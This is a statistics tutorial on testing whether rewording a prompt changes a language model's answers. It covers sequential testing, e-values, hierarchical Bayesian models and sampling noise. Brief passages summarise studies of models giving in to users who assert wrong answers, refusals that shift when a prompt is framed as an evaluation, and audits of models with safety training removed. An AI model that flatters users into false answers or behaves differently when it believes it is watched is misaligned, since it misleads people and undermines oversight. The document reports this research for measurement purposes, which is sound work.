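Often nobody can reconstruct how many prompts, metrics and subsets the analyst tried. In that case, the best remedy is to choose one comparison, decide in advance how to score and test it, and repeat it on fresh samples. The repeated test needs no correction, however many comparisons came before it. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% takes 79 new samples per phrasing.

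## Stopping early without raising the false-positive rate

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate only if the analyst fixes the number of samples in advance. Drawing answers in batches, recomputing the p-value after each batch, and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 raises that rate, because every extra look is another chance for noise to produce a p-value below 0.05. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

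Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how the false-positive rate rises when an analyst tests accumulating data at equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level. Two looks give a rate of about 8%, five give 14% and ten give 19%. The two-look rate applies to an analyst who draws 50 samples per phrasing, finds nothing significant, then draws 50 more and tests all 100. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain to appear eventually even if the wording has no effect, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

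### Planned looks

A group-sequential design fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a p-value threshold below 0.05 at each one, so that the false-positive rate over all of them is 5%. The two classic versions are the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming designs. The table gives their thresholds for five looks, with a maximum of 50 samples per phrasing.

| Samples per phrasing | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
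|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

If the counts at the last look were 30 against 40 "yes" answers, the p-value of 0.035 would be significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock. At the first look, the O'Brien–Fleming limit is so strict that only the most extreme result, ten "yes" answers against none, would pass.

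A fixed design needs 79 samples per phrasing to detect a difference between 60% and 80% with 80% power. A design with five O'Brien–Fleming looks needs a maximum of about 81, and one with five Pocock looks about 97, but either stops after about 64 on average if the difference is real. Both are worth using if the analyst can commit to a schedule of looks.

Some designs also let the analyst choose the size of the second batch after seeing the first. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe one based on the product of two p-values. For example, the analyst reports a shift after the first batch if its p-value is at most 0.02. Otherwise the analyst tests the second batch separately and reports a shift if the two p-values multiply to at most 0.0077. The overall false-positive rate is 0.02 + 0.0077 × ln(1/0.02), or 5%. After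 a first p-value of 0.10, the second batch needs 0.077 or less. (Both p-values should be one-sided, in a direction chosen beforehand. Otherwise two batches that point in opposite directions could count as joint evidence.)

### A test by betting

Newer methods need no schedule at all. They use an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, since a quantity that averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. An e-process is a running series of such numbers, updated as data arrive, which gives a valid e-value whenever the analyst stops and for whatever reason. Ville's inequality, from 1939, extends the one-in-20 limit to the whole series:

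$$P(E_t\ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t)\le\alpha.$$

The analyst can therefore check the e-process after every answer and report a shift as soon as it reaches 20, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

For two phrasings and yes/no answers, the analyst can build one as a series of bets:

1. start with a stake of 1 and choose a number λ between 0 and 1;
2. draw one answer to each phrasing, and leave the stake alone if they agree;
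3. multiply the stake by 1 + λ if only B's answer is "yes", and by 1 − λ if only A's is;
4. report a shift when the stake reaches 20.

If the phrasings have the same answer distribution, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the stake stays at 1 on average whatever the betting strategy.

Now suppose the "yes" rates are 50% for A and 70% for B. Only B's answer is "yes" in 35% of pairs, and only A's is in 15%. The stake's logarithm then grows fastest with λ = 0.4, by an average of

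$$0.35\ln 1.4+0.15\ln 0.6=0.041$$

per pair. Dividing ln 20 by this rate gives about 73 pairs. (The true average is slightly higher, though at most 81, because the last win usually carries the stake past 20.) A fixed two-sided test with 80% power needs 91 samples per phrasing.

This comparison overstates the bet's advantage. Choosing λ = 0.4 required knowing the true rates, and the analyst bet only on B having the higher rate. A one-sided fixed test needs 72 samples per phrasing, which removes the whole advantage. The 73 is also an average, and runs vary widely in length. If the analyst could collect only 91 pairs, the bet would detect the shift roughly 70% of the time. However, with no limit on the number of pairs, the bet eventually detects the shift with certainty, whereas the fixed test misses it one time in five.

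In the running example, suppose only B's answer was "yes" in 16 of the 50 pairs and only A's in 6. With λ = 0.4, the stake ends at 1.4¹⁶ × 0.6⁶, or about 10. That isn't enough to report a shift, although Boschloo's test gives a p-value of 0.035. But the analyst can keep drawing pairs and report a shift if the stake doubles.

The pairs must stay in the order they were collected, because re-pairing the answers afterwards would change the stake. The test only requires the two phrasings to have the same answer distribution within each pair, so the bets remain fair even if the provider updates the model halfway through the experiment.

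### When the right bet is unknown

A badly chosen λ can make the test miss a real shift. With λ = 0.4 and true rates of 55% and 65%, wins and losses nearly cancel, so the stake has almost no tendency to grow. With λ = 0.8, the stake tends to shrink even when the true rates are 50% and 70%.

The analyst can instead learn λ along the way. If only B's answer has been "yes" in $w$ pairs so far and only A's in $l$, a simple rule sets the next bet at λ = (w − l)/(w + l + 2). The bets remain fair because the analyst sets each one before seeing the pair it applies to. When A is ahead, λ is negative and the money moves to A, so the rule also makes the test two-sided. The stake at any point is

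$$\frac{2^{\,w+l}\,w!\,l!}{(w+l+1)!}.$$

For 16 against 6 this is only 2.4, because the early bets were small. With true rates of 50% and 70%, the rule takes roughly 110 pairs on average.

A simpler two-sided bet puts half the stake on each direction. The winning half then has to grow 40-fold, which takes about 90 pairs with λ = 0.4. The fixed two-sided test needs almost the same number, 91, and the analyst still has to guess λ for the bet.

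### More than two answers

Turner and colleagues give a bet that works for any set of answers. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions that the analyst expects under A and B, and let $m$ be their average. If A gives answer $x$ and B gives answer $y$, the stake is multiplied by

$$\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\times\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}.$$

If A and B share a distribution, the bet is fair whatever that distribution is. The averages of the two fractions then add up to 2, and two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1.

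In the airport example, suppose the true shares of "train", "taxi" and "bus" are 60%, 30% and 10% under the first wording and 60%, 10% and 30% under the second. An answer of "train" leaves the stake unchanged. "Taxi" multiplies it by 1.5 under the first wording and by 0.5 under the second, and "bus" does the opposite. The stake's natural logarithm grows by an average of 0.105 per pair, which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, so the stake reaches 20 after about 29 pairs. A chi-square test with a fixed sample size needs 48 samples per wording, but the bet again has an advantage because it uses the true distributions.

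For yes/no answers at 50% and 70%, this method takes about 71 pairs instead of 73, because pairs that agree also carry a little information. The bet that ignores pairs that agree is essentially a test Abraham Wald proposed in 1947. Turner and colleagues report that Wald's version grows more slowly than theirs.

When $p$ and $q$ are unknown, the analyst can estimate them from the earlier answers. For yes/no data, Turner and colleagues recommend adding 0.18 to each phrasing's counts of "yes" and "no" before calculating the rates, to avoid extreme early bets. In their simulations at 80% power, the test needed close to the same number of samples on average as Fisher's exact test, but the analyst had to plan for a higher maximum. When the test included a correct guess about the size of the shift, the average fell well below Fisher's requirement. When the guess was much too small, the test needed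 more samples.

Free text has too many possible answers for this. Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier on the earlier batches to tell the two sources apart. They then compare how well it predicts the source of each text in the next batch with the best prediction possible if the sources were identical. Each comparison gives an e-value, and the product of the e-values so far is the running stake.

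### Confidence sequences and negligible shifts

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as a p-value, since its coverage holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to track a model's accuracy on a benchmark and stop once the estimate is precise enough. *CELEUS* (2026) builds similar intervals from e-processes and also chooses the most informative test items.

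Confidence sequences allow early stopping but are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. If one phrasing gets 30 "yes" answers out of 50 and the other gets 40, the ordinary interval for the difference runs from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points. A standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at around 50 samples per phrasing, runs from about −7 to 47.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops sampling when the estimate is precise enough. It relies on the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule, but this principle doesn't limit the false-positive rate. When no shift exists, an analyst who samples until a 95% Bayesian interval excludes zero can still report one far more than 5% of the time. Stopping when the interval is narrow is much safer, because the width gives little information about the direction of the difference. The method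 also assumes that the test items are in random order, and a change in the model during the evaluation can invalidate it.

A confidence sequence also lets the analyst stop once the whole interval lies inside the equivalence margin, which shows that the shift is negligible. Alternatively, the analyst can run two bets, one against a shift of at least $+m$ and one against a shift of $-m$ or below, and claim equivalence when both stakes have reached 20. Suppose both "yes" rates are 70% and the margin is 10 points. With the best fixed bets, each stake takes on average about 250 pairs to reach 20, and it takes on average nearly 400 pairs for both to get there. The fixed equivalence test needs 360 samples per phrasing for 80% power, so stopping early gains little here.

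The analyst can run these bets alongside the test for a shift without correcting for multiple testing. The shift can't be both zero and beyond the margin, so only one kind of false claim is possible in any experiment.

An analyst can always stop early if significance looks out of reach. Doing so never adds false positives, but it can miss a real effect, and the result is inconclusive.

### Combining questions

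If the answers to different questions are independent, the analyst can multiply their e-values to test whether any question has a shift. An e-value of 1.5 is weak evidence, but the product of 40 of them is about 11 million. The product is a poor test when only one question shifts. If one e-value is 1,000 and the other 39 are 0.5, the product is almost zero, while the average is about 25. The average is also valid when the e-values depend on one another.

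Identifying which questions shifted requires a stricter rule. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, study a rule that reports a question only if every group of questions containing it has an average e-value of at least 20. This keeps the family-wise error rate below 5% even if the analyst checks after every answer. Suppose three questions have e-values of 50, 30 and 4. The first passes because its lowest group average, with the third, is 27. The second fails because it averages 17 with the third. A Bonferroni correction would require an e-value of 60 for each question and report none. Hartog and Lei add that ordinary p-values are often much more powerful when sample sizes are fixed, and that the gain from averaging doesn't make up the difference.

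Testing by betting doesn't correct for clustering, so a claim about phrasings in general needs a fresh pair of phrasings for each bet. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a benchmark of how models read financial charts, Wang (2026) proposes a betting protocol that accounts for blocks of related data, for use with models billed per call.

### The cost of using the whole budget

Stopping a betting test early saves samples only if its stake grows quickly. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares tests on 100 measurements whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero. An ordinary one-sided test, run once after all 100 measurements, has 91% power. A betting test has 79% power if its bets are based on the true mean, and 47% if the mean has to be estimated from the data.

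They show that this loss is avoidable. The analyst chooses an ordinary test for the full budget and tracks the probability that the test will reject, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. If the phrasings' shared "yes" rate is unknown, the analyst takes the lowest value of this probability over all possible rates. At the full budget, the result matches that of the ordinary test, so no power is lost.

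However, an analyst can report a shift early at the full 5% level only when that probability is exactly 1, which for yes/no answers means that the remaining samples can't change the outcome. In Koning and van Meer's example, it exceeded 0.999 after 77 measurements but could not reach 1 before the last measurement. A more practical rule, from 1982, is to plan the final test at the 4.5% level and stop once the probability passes 0.9. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.045/0.9, or 5%.

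A bet that stops before reaching a conclusion can also still be used. Koning and van Meer show that the analyst can multiply the current stake by 0.05 and use the product as the significance level of an ordinary test on fresh answers. A stake of 10 gives a level of 50%, and a stake of 0.2 gives a level of 1%.

### Uses with language models

Most published applications compare models or check their performance, but the same bets work for testing rewordings. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning had changed a model's behaviour. They sent each prompt to the old and new versions and scored each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, set each bet.

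In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three small open models, saved ten altered versions of each, and ran the test 48 times per version with up to 2,000 samples. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

A second version of the test ignores changes smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ by dividing the stake by $e^{\varepsilon}$ after each pair. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the distance between Llama 3's score distributions with and without worked examples in the prompt. With this tolerance, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialized multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. This was an easy case because the worked examples had raised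 Llama 3's average translation score from 0.168 to 0.177, while the multilingual model scored 0.297.

To test a rewording, an analyst could send the same model both phrasings of each question and compare the overall distributions of scores. This test could miss changes in score that cancel out across questions.

Zhou and colleagues use earlier results to choose which cases to examine next. Their null hypothesis is that a system meets a performance threshold in every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. They audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a simulation with science questions, an auditor given the weak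 group in advance needed only 15 to 25 observations.

The same approach could search a large set of questions for one that is sensitive to wording. Analysts may switch to whichever question looks most promising, as long as they place each bet before seeing the answers it covers. A search that finds nothing may have missed a sensitive question, and how likely that is depends on the search strategy. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed systems that had a real weakness.

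## Bayesian hierarchical models of answers by phrasing

When an analyst tests many phrasings separately, the answers to one phrasing don't affect the estimate for another. A hierarchical model uses all the answers to estimate the phrasings' "yes" rates together. It treats the rates as draws from a common distribution, which it also estimates. Most such analyses are Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data, and updates it with the observed answers to get a posterior.

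### Yes/no answers and partial pooling

Let $p_j$ be the chance of "yes" under phrasing $j$, and $y_j$ the number of "yes" answers in $n_j$ samples. The beta-binomial model is

$$p_j\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa\mu,\ \kappa(1-\mu)\big),\qquad y_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,p_j).$$

The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1. Here $\mu$ is the question's mean "yes" rate across phrasings, and the concentration $\kappa$ determines how close the rates for individual phrasings are to $\mu$. These rates have variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$, so the intra-cluster correlation is $1/(\kappa+1)$, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 9. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same distribution for a language model's repeated ratings of one item, which are also correlated.

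Suppose $\mu$ is 0.7, $\kappa$ is 10, and a phrasing gets 9 "yes" answers out of 10. The posterior mean of its rate is

$$\frac{\kappa\mu+y_j}{\kappa+n_j}=\frac{7+9}{10+10}=0.8.$$

The prior counts as ten extra answers, seven of them "yes", and moves the estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, halfway to the prior mean of 0.7. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. With 90 "yes" answers out of 100, the estimate would be 0.88, because the data would outweigh the prior. The 95% credible interval for 9 "yes" answers out of 10 runs from about 60% to 94%. Unlike a confidence interval, it contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

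When a question has more than two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta. Each answer $k$ has a mean share $\mu_k$, and its estimated share under phrasing $j$ is $(\kappa\mu_k+y_{jk})/(\kappa+n_j)$. In the airport example, the first wording got 30 "train", 15 "taxi" and 5 "bus" answers. With mean shares of 60%, 20% and 20% and a $\kappa$ of 10, the estimates are 60%, 28% and 12%. This Dirichlet-multinomial model has only one $\kappa$, so it fits badly if wording affects refusals much more than it affects the other answers.

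In practice, the analyst has to estimate $\mu$ and $\kappa$ too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* fits a beta-binomial model to clustered questions with a simple method that also works for phrasings. The analyst

1. draws 10,000 pairs of $\mu$ and $\kappa$ from the prior;
2. calculates how probable the observed counts are under each pair;
3. redraws from these pairs, with replacement, in proportion to those probabilities;
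4. draws a rate for each phrasing from its beta posterior under each redrawn pair.

### Many questions

When an analyst applies several templates to many questions, a logistic model can separate their effects. It gives the log-odds of "yes" for question $i$ under template $j$ as

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha+q_i+t_j+c_{ij}.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ sets the overall level, $q_i$ is the effect of question $i$, $t_j$ is the effect of template $j$ on every question, and the interaction $c_{ij}$ is the template's extra effect on question $i$. Each kind of effect is normally distributed around zero with its own standard deviation, $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_t$ or $\sigma_c$. Shifts that cancel across questions produce a large $\sigma_c$ and a small $\sigma_t$. If each question has its own paraphrases, the analyst drops $t_j$, because the third paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the third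 paraphrase of another. Estimating $\sigma_c$ requires several samples for each combination of question and phrasing.

Helm and Priebe use the same kind of hierarchical model for their simulated shoppers, with personas in place of questions. For most of their ten language models, they estimate that part of the wording effect is common to all personas.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) studied whether five models that reason about images give in when a user asserts a wrong answer. The user applied one of five kinds of pressure, such as a bare statement or an appeal to authority. In a follow-up on a subset of the data, the researchers added three paraphrases of each kind and modelled the variation between paraphrases within each kind. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of one kind.

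Islam and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the kind of pressure, not the wording. But if those spreads are standard deviations, a study with one wording per kind of pressure would put two randomly chosen kinds in the wrong order about one time in seven, even with unlimited samples. Bare statements produced the most capitulation in every analysis they describe, but the order of the weaker kinds changed with the paraphrases.

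### Reading the posterior

The spread between phrasings is easier to interpret in percentage points than as $\kappa$. With a mean "yes" rate of 70% and a $\kappa$ of 10, the rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points across phrasings. The model doesn't allow a spread of exactly zero, so a posterior interval for the spread that excludes zero isn't evidence that wording matters.

For a single shift, too, the model gives exact equality a probability of zero, so the analyst should ask how likely the shift is to exceed a margin. If phrasing A gets 30 "yes" answers out of 50 and phrasing B gets 40 out of 50, then with $\mu=0.7$ and $\kappa=10$ the estimated rates are 62% and 78%. The probability that B's rate is higher is about 98%, and the probability that it is higher by more than 10 points is about 79%. The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prior already gave a 60% probability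 that the two rates differed by more than 10 points in one direction or the other.

A hierarchical model can also predict the "yes" rate of an untested phrasing. With the same $\mu$ and $\kappa$, that rate has a 95% probability of being between 40% and 93%, and a 9% probability of being below 50%, which would make "no" the more common answer.

### When the prior decides the answer

Two phrasings give almost no information about $\kappa$. The counts 30 and 40 are only about 1.2 times as probable with a $\kappa$ of 100 as with a $\kappa$ of 10. Yet raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 100 changes the estimated rates to 67% and 73% and lowers the probability that B exceeds A by more than 10 points from 79% to 26%. Twenty phrasings give more information but still leave $\kappa$ uncertain. The concentration $\kappa$ equals the variance ratio $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ in the formulas for dividing a budget,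 and the pilot with 20 phrasings and ten samples of each narrowed that ratio only to between 3 and 59.

Copying a prior from another kind of study is therefore risky. For questions grouped into tasks, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* gives the concentration $\kappa$ an exponential prior with a mean of 1, so the probability that $\kappa$ is 10 or more is about 1 in 22,000. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework and software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes an example with nearly the opposite assumption. It gives the standard deviation between subject areas a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. For "yes" rates near 70%, this puts 95% of the probability on a $\kappa$ above roughly 120.

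In that example, thousands of answers outweighed the prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rate was 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items, a difference of about 1.8 in log-odds. A handful of phrasings with ten samples each could not outweigh the same prior, so the analyst would find almost no wording effect, regardless of the effect's true size.

*HiBayES* also estimates how reasoning effort affects success for four models, two of which were run at only one effort level. It reports that the effects for those two were not different from zero. Data from a single effort level can't show whether effort matters, so the posteriors for those effects mostly reproduce the prior, which was centred on zero.

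### Unanimous answers

If a phrasing gets only "yes" answers, the estimate of its log-odds would be infinite without a prior, so the prior determines how large the estimate is. For 10 "yes" answers out of 10, the most probable log-odds value corresponds to a "yes" rate of 84% under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 96% if the standard deviation is 3. When many phrasings get unanimous answers, the analyst should report results under more than one reasonable prior.

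The shape of the distribution also matters. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. A beta distribution can fit this pattern because it is U-shaped when $\kappa\mu$ and $\kappa(1-\mu)$ are both below 1. Their beta-binomial model scored better than a binomial model on WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model predicts new data.

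They also compared it with a binomial model that left out reasoning effort, and took the fuller model's better score as evidence that effort matters. But the binomial model also lacks the beta distribution, and that difference alone could explain the score. The estimated effects of effort, which are better evidence, were clearly positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

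### Phrasings that don't belong together

Partial pooling assumes that the phrasings are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the answers, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher "yes" rate from one than from another. A paraphrase that changes the meaning breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, two of 20 phrasings accidentally asked something else and had a "yes" rate of 20% instead of 70%, which lowers the best-fitting $\kappa$ to about 9. Pooling then hides the mistake by pulling the estimates for the two odd phrasings towards the question's mean of 65%. If one of them gets 2 "yes" answers out of 10, its estimated rate is 41%.

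Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, say that an analyst may average over a feature of the prompt only if its versions are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name the version. They tested models on 2,365 school science questions, using 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order, both with and without two solved examples in the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without the examples and trailed by 16.6 points with them. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni therefore pool over wording and option order, but analyse the two settings separately.

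Near-copies of a prompt are a milder problem, and adding a level to the model can solve it. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by embedding similarity and fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to the groups. They report that this reduced the mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts.

### Comparison with p-values and corrections

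A posterior probability is the probability that a hypothesis is true given the data, which is what most readers want to know. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* acknowledges this advantage, although its software uses frequentist methods, and notes that people already misread confidence intervals as posterior probability statements.

Shrinkage also reduces false alarms when an analyst compares many phrasings. Suppose ten phrasings all have a 70% chance of "yes" and get 50 samples each, and the analyst reports every pair where one rate is higher with a posterior probability above 97.5%. With $\kappa = 100$, the model shrinks a 20-point gap to about 7 points, and the analyst falsely reports a given pair about 0.07% of the time. That is stricter than a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, which allows 0.11%. With $\kappa = 10$, the gap shrinks only to 17 points and the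 false-report rate is about 3%, not much better than the 5% with no correction.

When the analyst estimates $\kappa$ from the data, the estimate tends to be large, and shrinkage strong, if answers vary across phrasings no more than expected from sampling noise. With few phrasings, however, the prior largely determines the amount of shrinkage and therefore the false-positive rate. Luettgau and colleagues' claim that hierarchical models need no adjustment for multiple comparisons is therefore too strong.

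If the true rates come from the assumed prior distribution, 95% of the statements with a posterior probability of 95% will be true, even if the analyst picks out the most striking ones. This guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for every possible set of true rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also averaged coverage over a prior. In each experiment, the researchers drew 100 true values from a prior and simulated 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 answers. On clustered data, only the Bayesian interval from a clustered model had the right coverage at every size. The test favoured that interval because the simulated data followed its prior. In separate checks with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the standard-error formulas.

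Software that approximates a posterior can make it too narrow. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fitted a logistic model with an effect for each item to test whether framing a prompt as an evaluation changes refusals more in some language models than in others. The 95% credible interval for this difference ran from 0.39 to 0.94 in log-odds. The researchers warn that this interval is narrower than the one from clustered standard errors, partly because the logistic model assumes exchangeable items and partly because their approximation understates the posterior's tails.

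*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that estimated reasoning effects from hierarchical Bayesian models were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. Some of that stability must come from the prior, which stays the same however little data there is, so a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

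*HiBayES* gives a misleading rule for comparing two rates, which counts them as different if their credible intervals don't overlap and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose phrasing A gets 6 "yes" answers out of 10 and phrasing B gets 700 out of 1,000. With a flat prior, A's interval runs from 32% to 84% and contains B's, so the rates count as equivalent, although they could plausibly differ by nearly 40 points. If A instead gets 30 out of 50 and B gets 40 out of 50, the intervals overlap but neither contains the other, so the rates count as neither different nor equivalent, although the probability that B's is higher is almost 99%. It is better to use the posterior of the difference, and to claim equivalence only if nearly all of it lies inside a margin fixed in advance.

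### Checking the model

Before using the data, the analyst checks the prior by drawing parameters from it, simulating answers from them, and looking for implausible results. This can reveal that a prior that looks neutral actually favors extreme answers. For example, a normal prior on the intercept in log-odds, centered at zero with a standard deviation of 10, puts 77% of its probability on "yes" rates below 5% or above 95%.

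A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted hierarchical model and compares them with the real one. It should compare features that the hierarchical model could get wrong, such as the lowest "yes" rate or the number of unanimous phrasings. If 18 phrasings get about 70% "yes" and two get 20%, with 50 samples of each, the simulated datasets will rarely show this pattern. The analyst should then reread the two outlying phrasings before trusting the estimated spread across phrasings.

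The analyst should also simulate data from known parameters and run the complete analysis on them. If the parameters are drawn from the prior, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true values. A much lower share points to a mistake in the code or a poor approximation. The analyst can then repeat the simulation with the same "yes" rate for every phrasing, using the planned numbers of phrasings and samples and the planned rule for reporting a shift. The share of these simulations that meet the rule estimates the false-positive rate at that "yes" rate. If it is too high, the analyst can raise the posterior probability required to report a shift, and should do so before collecting the real answers.

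## How much reported sensitivity to wording exceeds sampling noise

Published figures for sensitivity to wording range from almost nothing to 76 points of accuracy. Many of them include sampling noise as well as the effect of wording, and readers can separate the two only if the researchers also measured the noise.

To do that, researchers have to sample the same phrasing repeatedly, as well as the rewordings. Yang and colleagues' paraphrase baseline instead tests whether a deliberate edit matters more than a rewording does. Comparisons within one phrasing and between phrasings need the same questions, model, temperature, scoring and number of samples. Suppose an analyst draws 20 samples of the original question and four of each rewording, and the chance of "yes" is 50% for every phrasing. The observed "yes" rates of the original and a rewording will differ by 22 points on average, while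 those of two halves of the 20 original samples will differ by only 18. The rewordings would seem to matter purely because they got fewer samples.

The study also has to report the uncertainty of the difference between the two comparisons, since an interval on one of them doesn't show how far apart they are. The rewordings have to ask the same thing as the original, a requirement that studies often fail to meet.

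### Ten identical prompts

The headline result is typically the gap between the best and worst of several prompts. Suppose a study tries ten prompts on the same 200 questions, samples one answer per question and prompt, and finds that accuracy ranges from 46% to 55%. Ten identical prompts would be expected to produce the same 9-point gap from sampling noise alone.

If the model has a chance $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly, a single answer to that question has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Write $\bar v$ for the average of these variances over $Q$ questions. The standard error of one prompt's score is $\sqrt{\bar v/Q}$, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $k$ identical prompts is about

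$$d_k\sqrt{\frac{\bar v}{Q}},$$

where $d_k$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.13 for two prompts, 3.08 for ten and 5.02 for 100. If the chances $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\bar v$ is 1/6. With 200 questions, the standard error is then 2.9 points and the expected gap is 3.08 × 2.9, or 8.9 points. With 100 identical prompts, it would be 14.5 points.

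The usual formula for a score of 50% uses a variance of 1/4 and predicts a gap of 10.9 points. That is too high here because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty don't contribute to the gap.

An analyst can estimate $\bar v$ by asking every question twice with the same prompt and halving the rate at which the two answers disagree. A value of 1/6 therefore means that repeats disagree a third of the time, which is high. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical experiment, repeats disagreed 2.5% to 23.7% of the time. At those rates, the highest and lowest scores from ten runs of the same prompt on 200 questions would differ by about 2.4 to 7.5 points.

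Sampling noise should be subtracted from the observed scores as a variance, because subtracting the gap expected from noise alone underestimates the true gap between the best and worst prompts. Suppose the ten prompts have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the true gap averages 6.2 points. Sampling noise with a standard deviation of 2.9 points raises the average observed gap to about 10.8, and subtracting the 8.9 points expected from noise alone would leave less than 2. The observed scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and 3.5² − 2.9² is approximately 2², which recovers the true standard deviation.

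### Scores without sampling noise

This calculation doesn't apply when a prompt gets the same score on every run, as it does with log-likelihood scoring, or at temperature 0 on a system that reliably repeats its answers. Any difference in score between prompts is then due to the prompts.

The best-known large figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that changes in format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) still cites this result as evidence of prompt sensitivity. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large on a test of any useful size. But 76 points is a maximum, for a small model that is now three years old, and Hua and colleagues' results show that the scoring method alone can create gaps of about this size.

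Even if a gap in scores is deterministic, it also doesn't show that one prompt is better in general. Suppose a model always repeats its answers, but the effect of each prompt on each answer is as arbitrary as a weighted coin toss, with the same chances $p_i$ as before. The ten scores would again differ by about 9 points, and every rerun would reproduce the gap exactly. The wording would have changed the answers, but the highest-scoring prompt would have no expected advantage on another 200 questions.

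Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, avoid both problems with temperature 0, a fixed seed and a large test. They tested 23 models on original and rewritten versions of nearly 16,000 MMLU questions. One rewrite replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. With synonyms, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points, and McNemar's test was significant for 22 of the 23 models. With the new sentence structure, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points, and the test was significant for 19 models.

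Even if 2% of answers still changed at random from one run to the next, the difference between two runs of this test would have a standard error of only about 0.1 points. Both average drops are much larger.

The drop for synonyms may also come from the loss of technical terms. Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep these terms, but one of their examples breaks this rule. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Another option changes from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the subject could fail the rewritten question, so the 7.7 points partly measure the loss of standard terms. The new sentence structures keep the original words, which makes 1.6 points the better estimate of the effect of wording.

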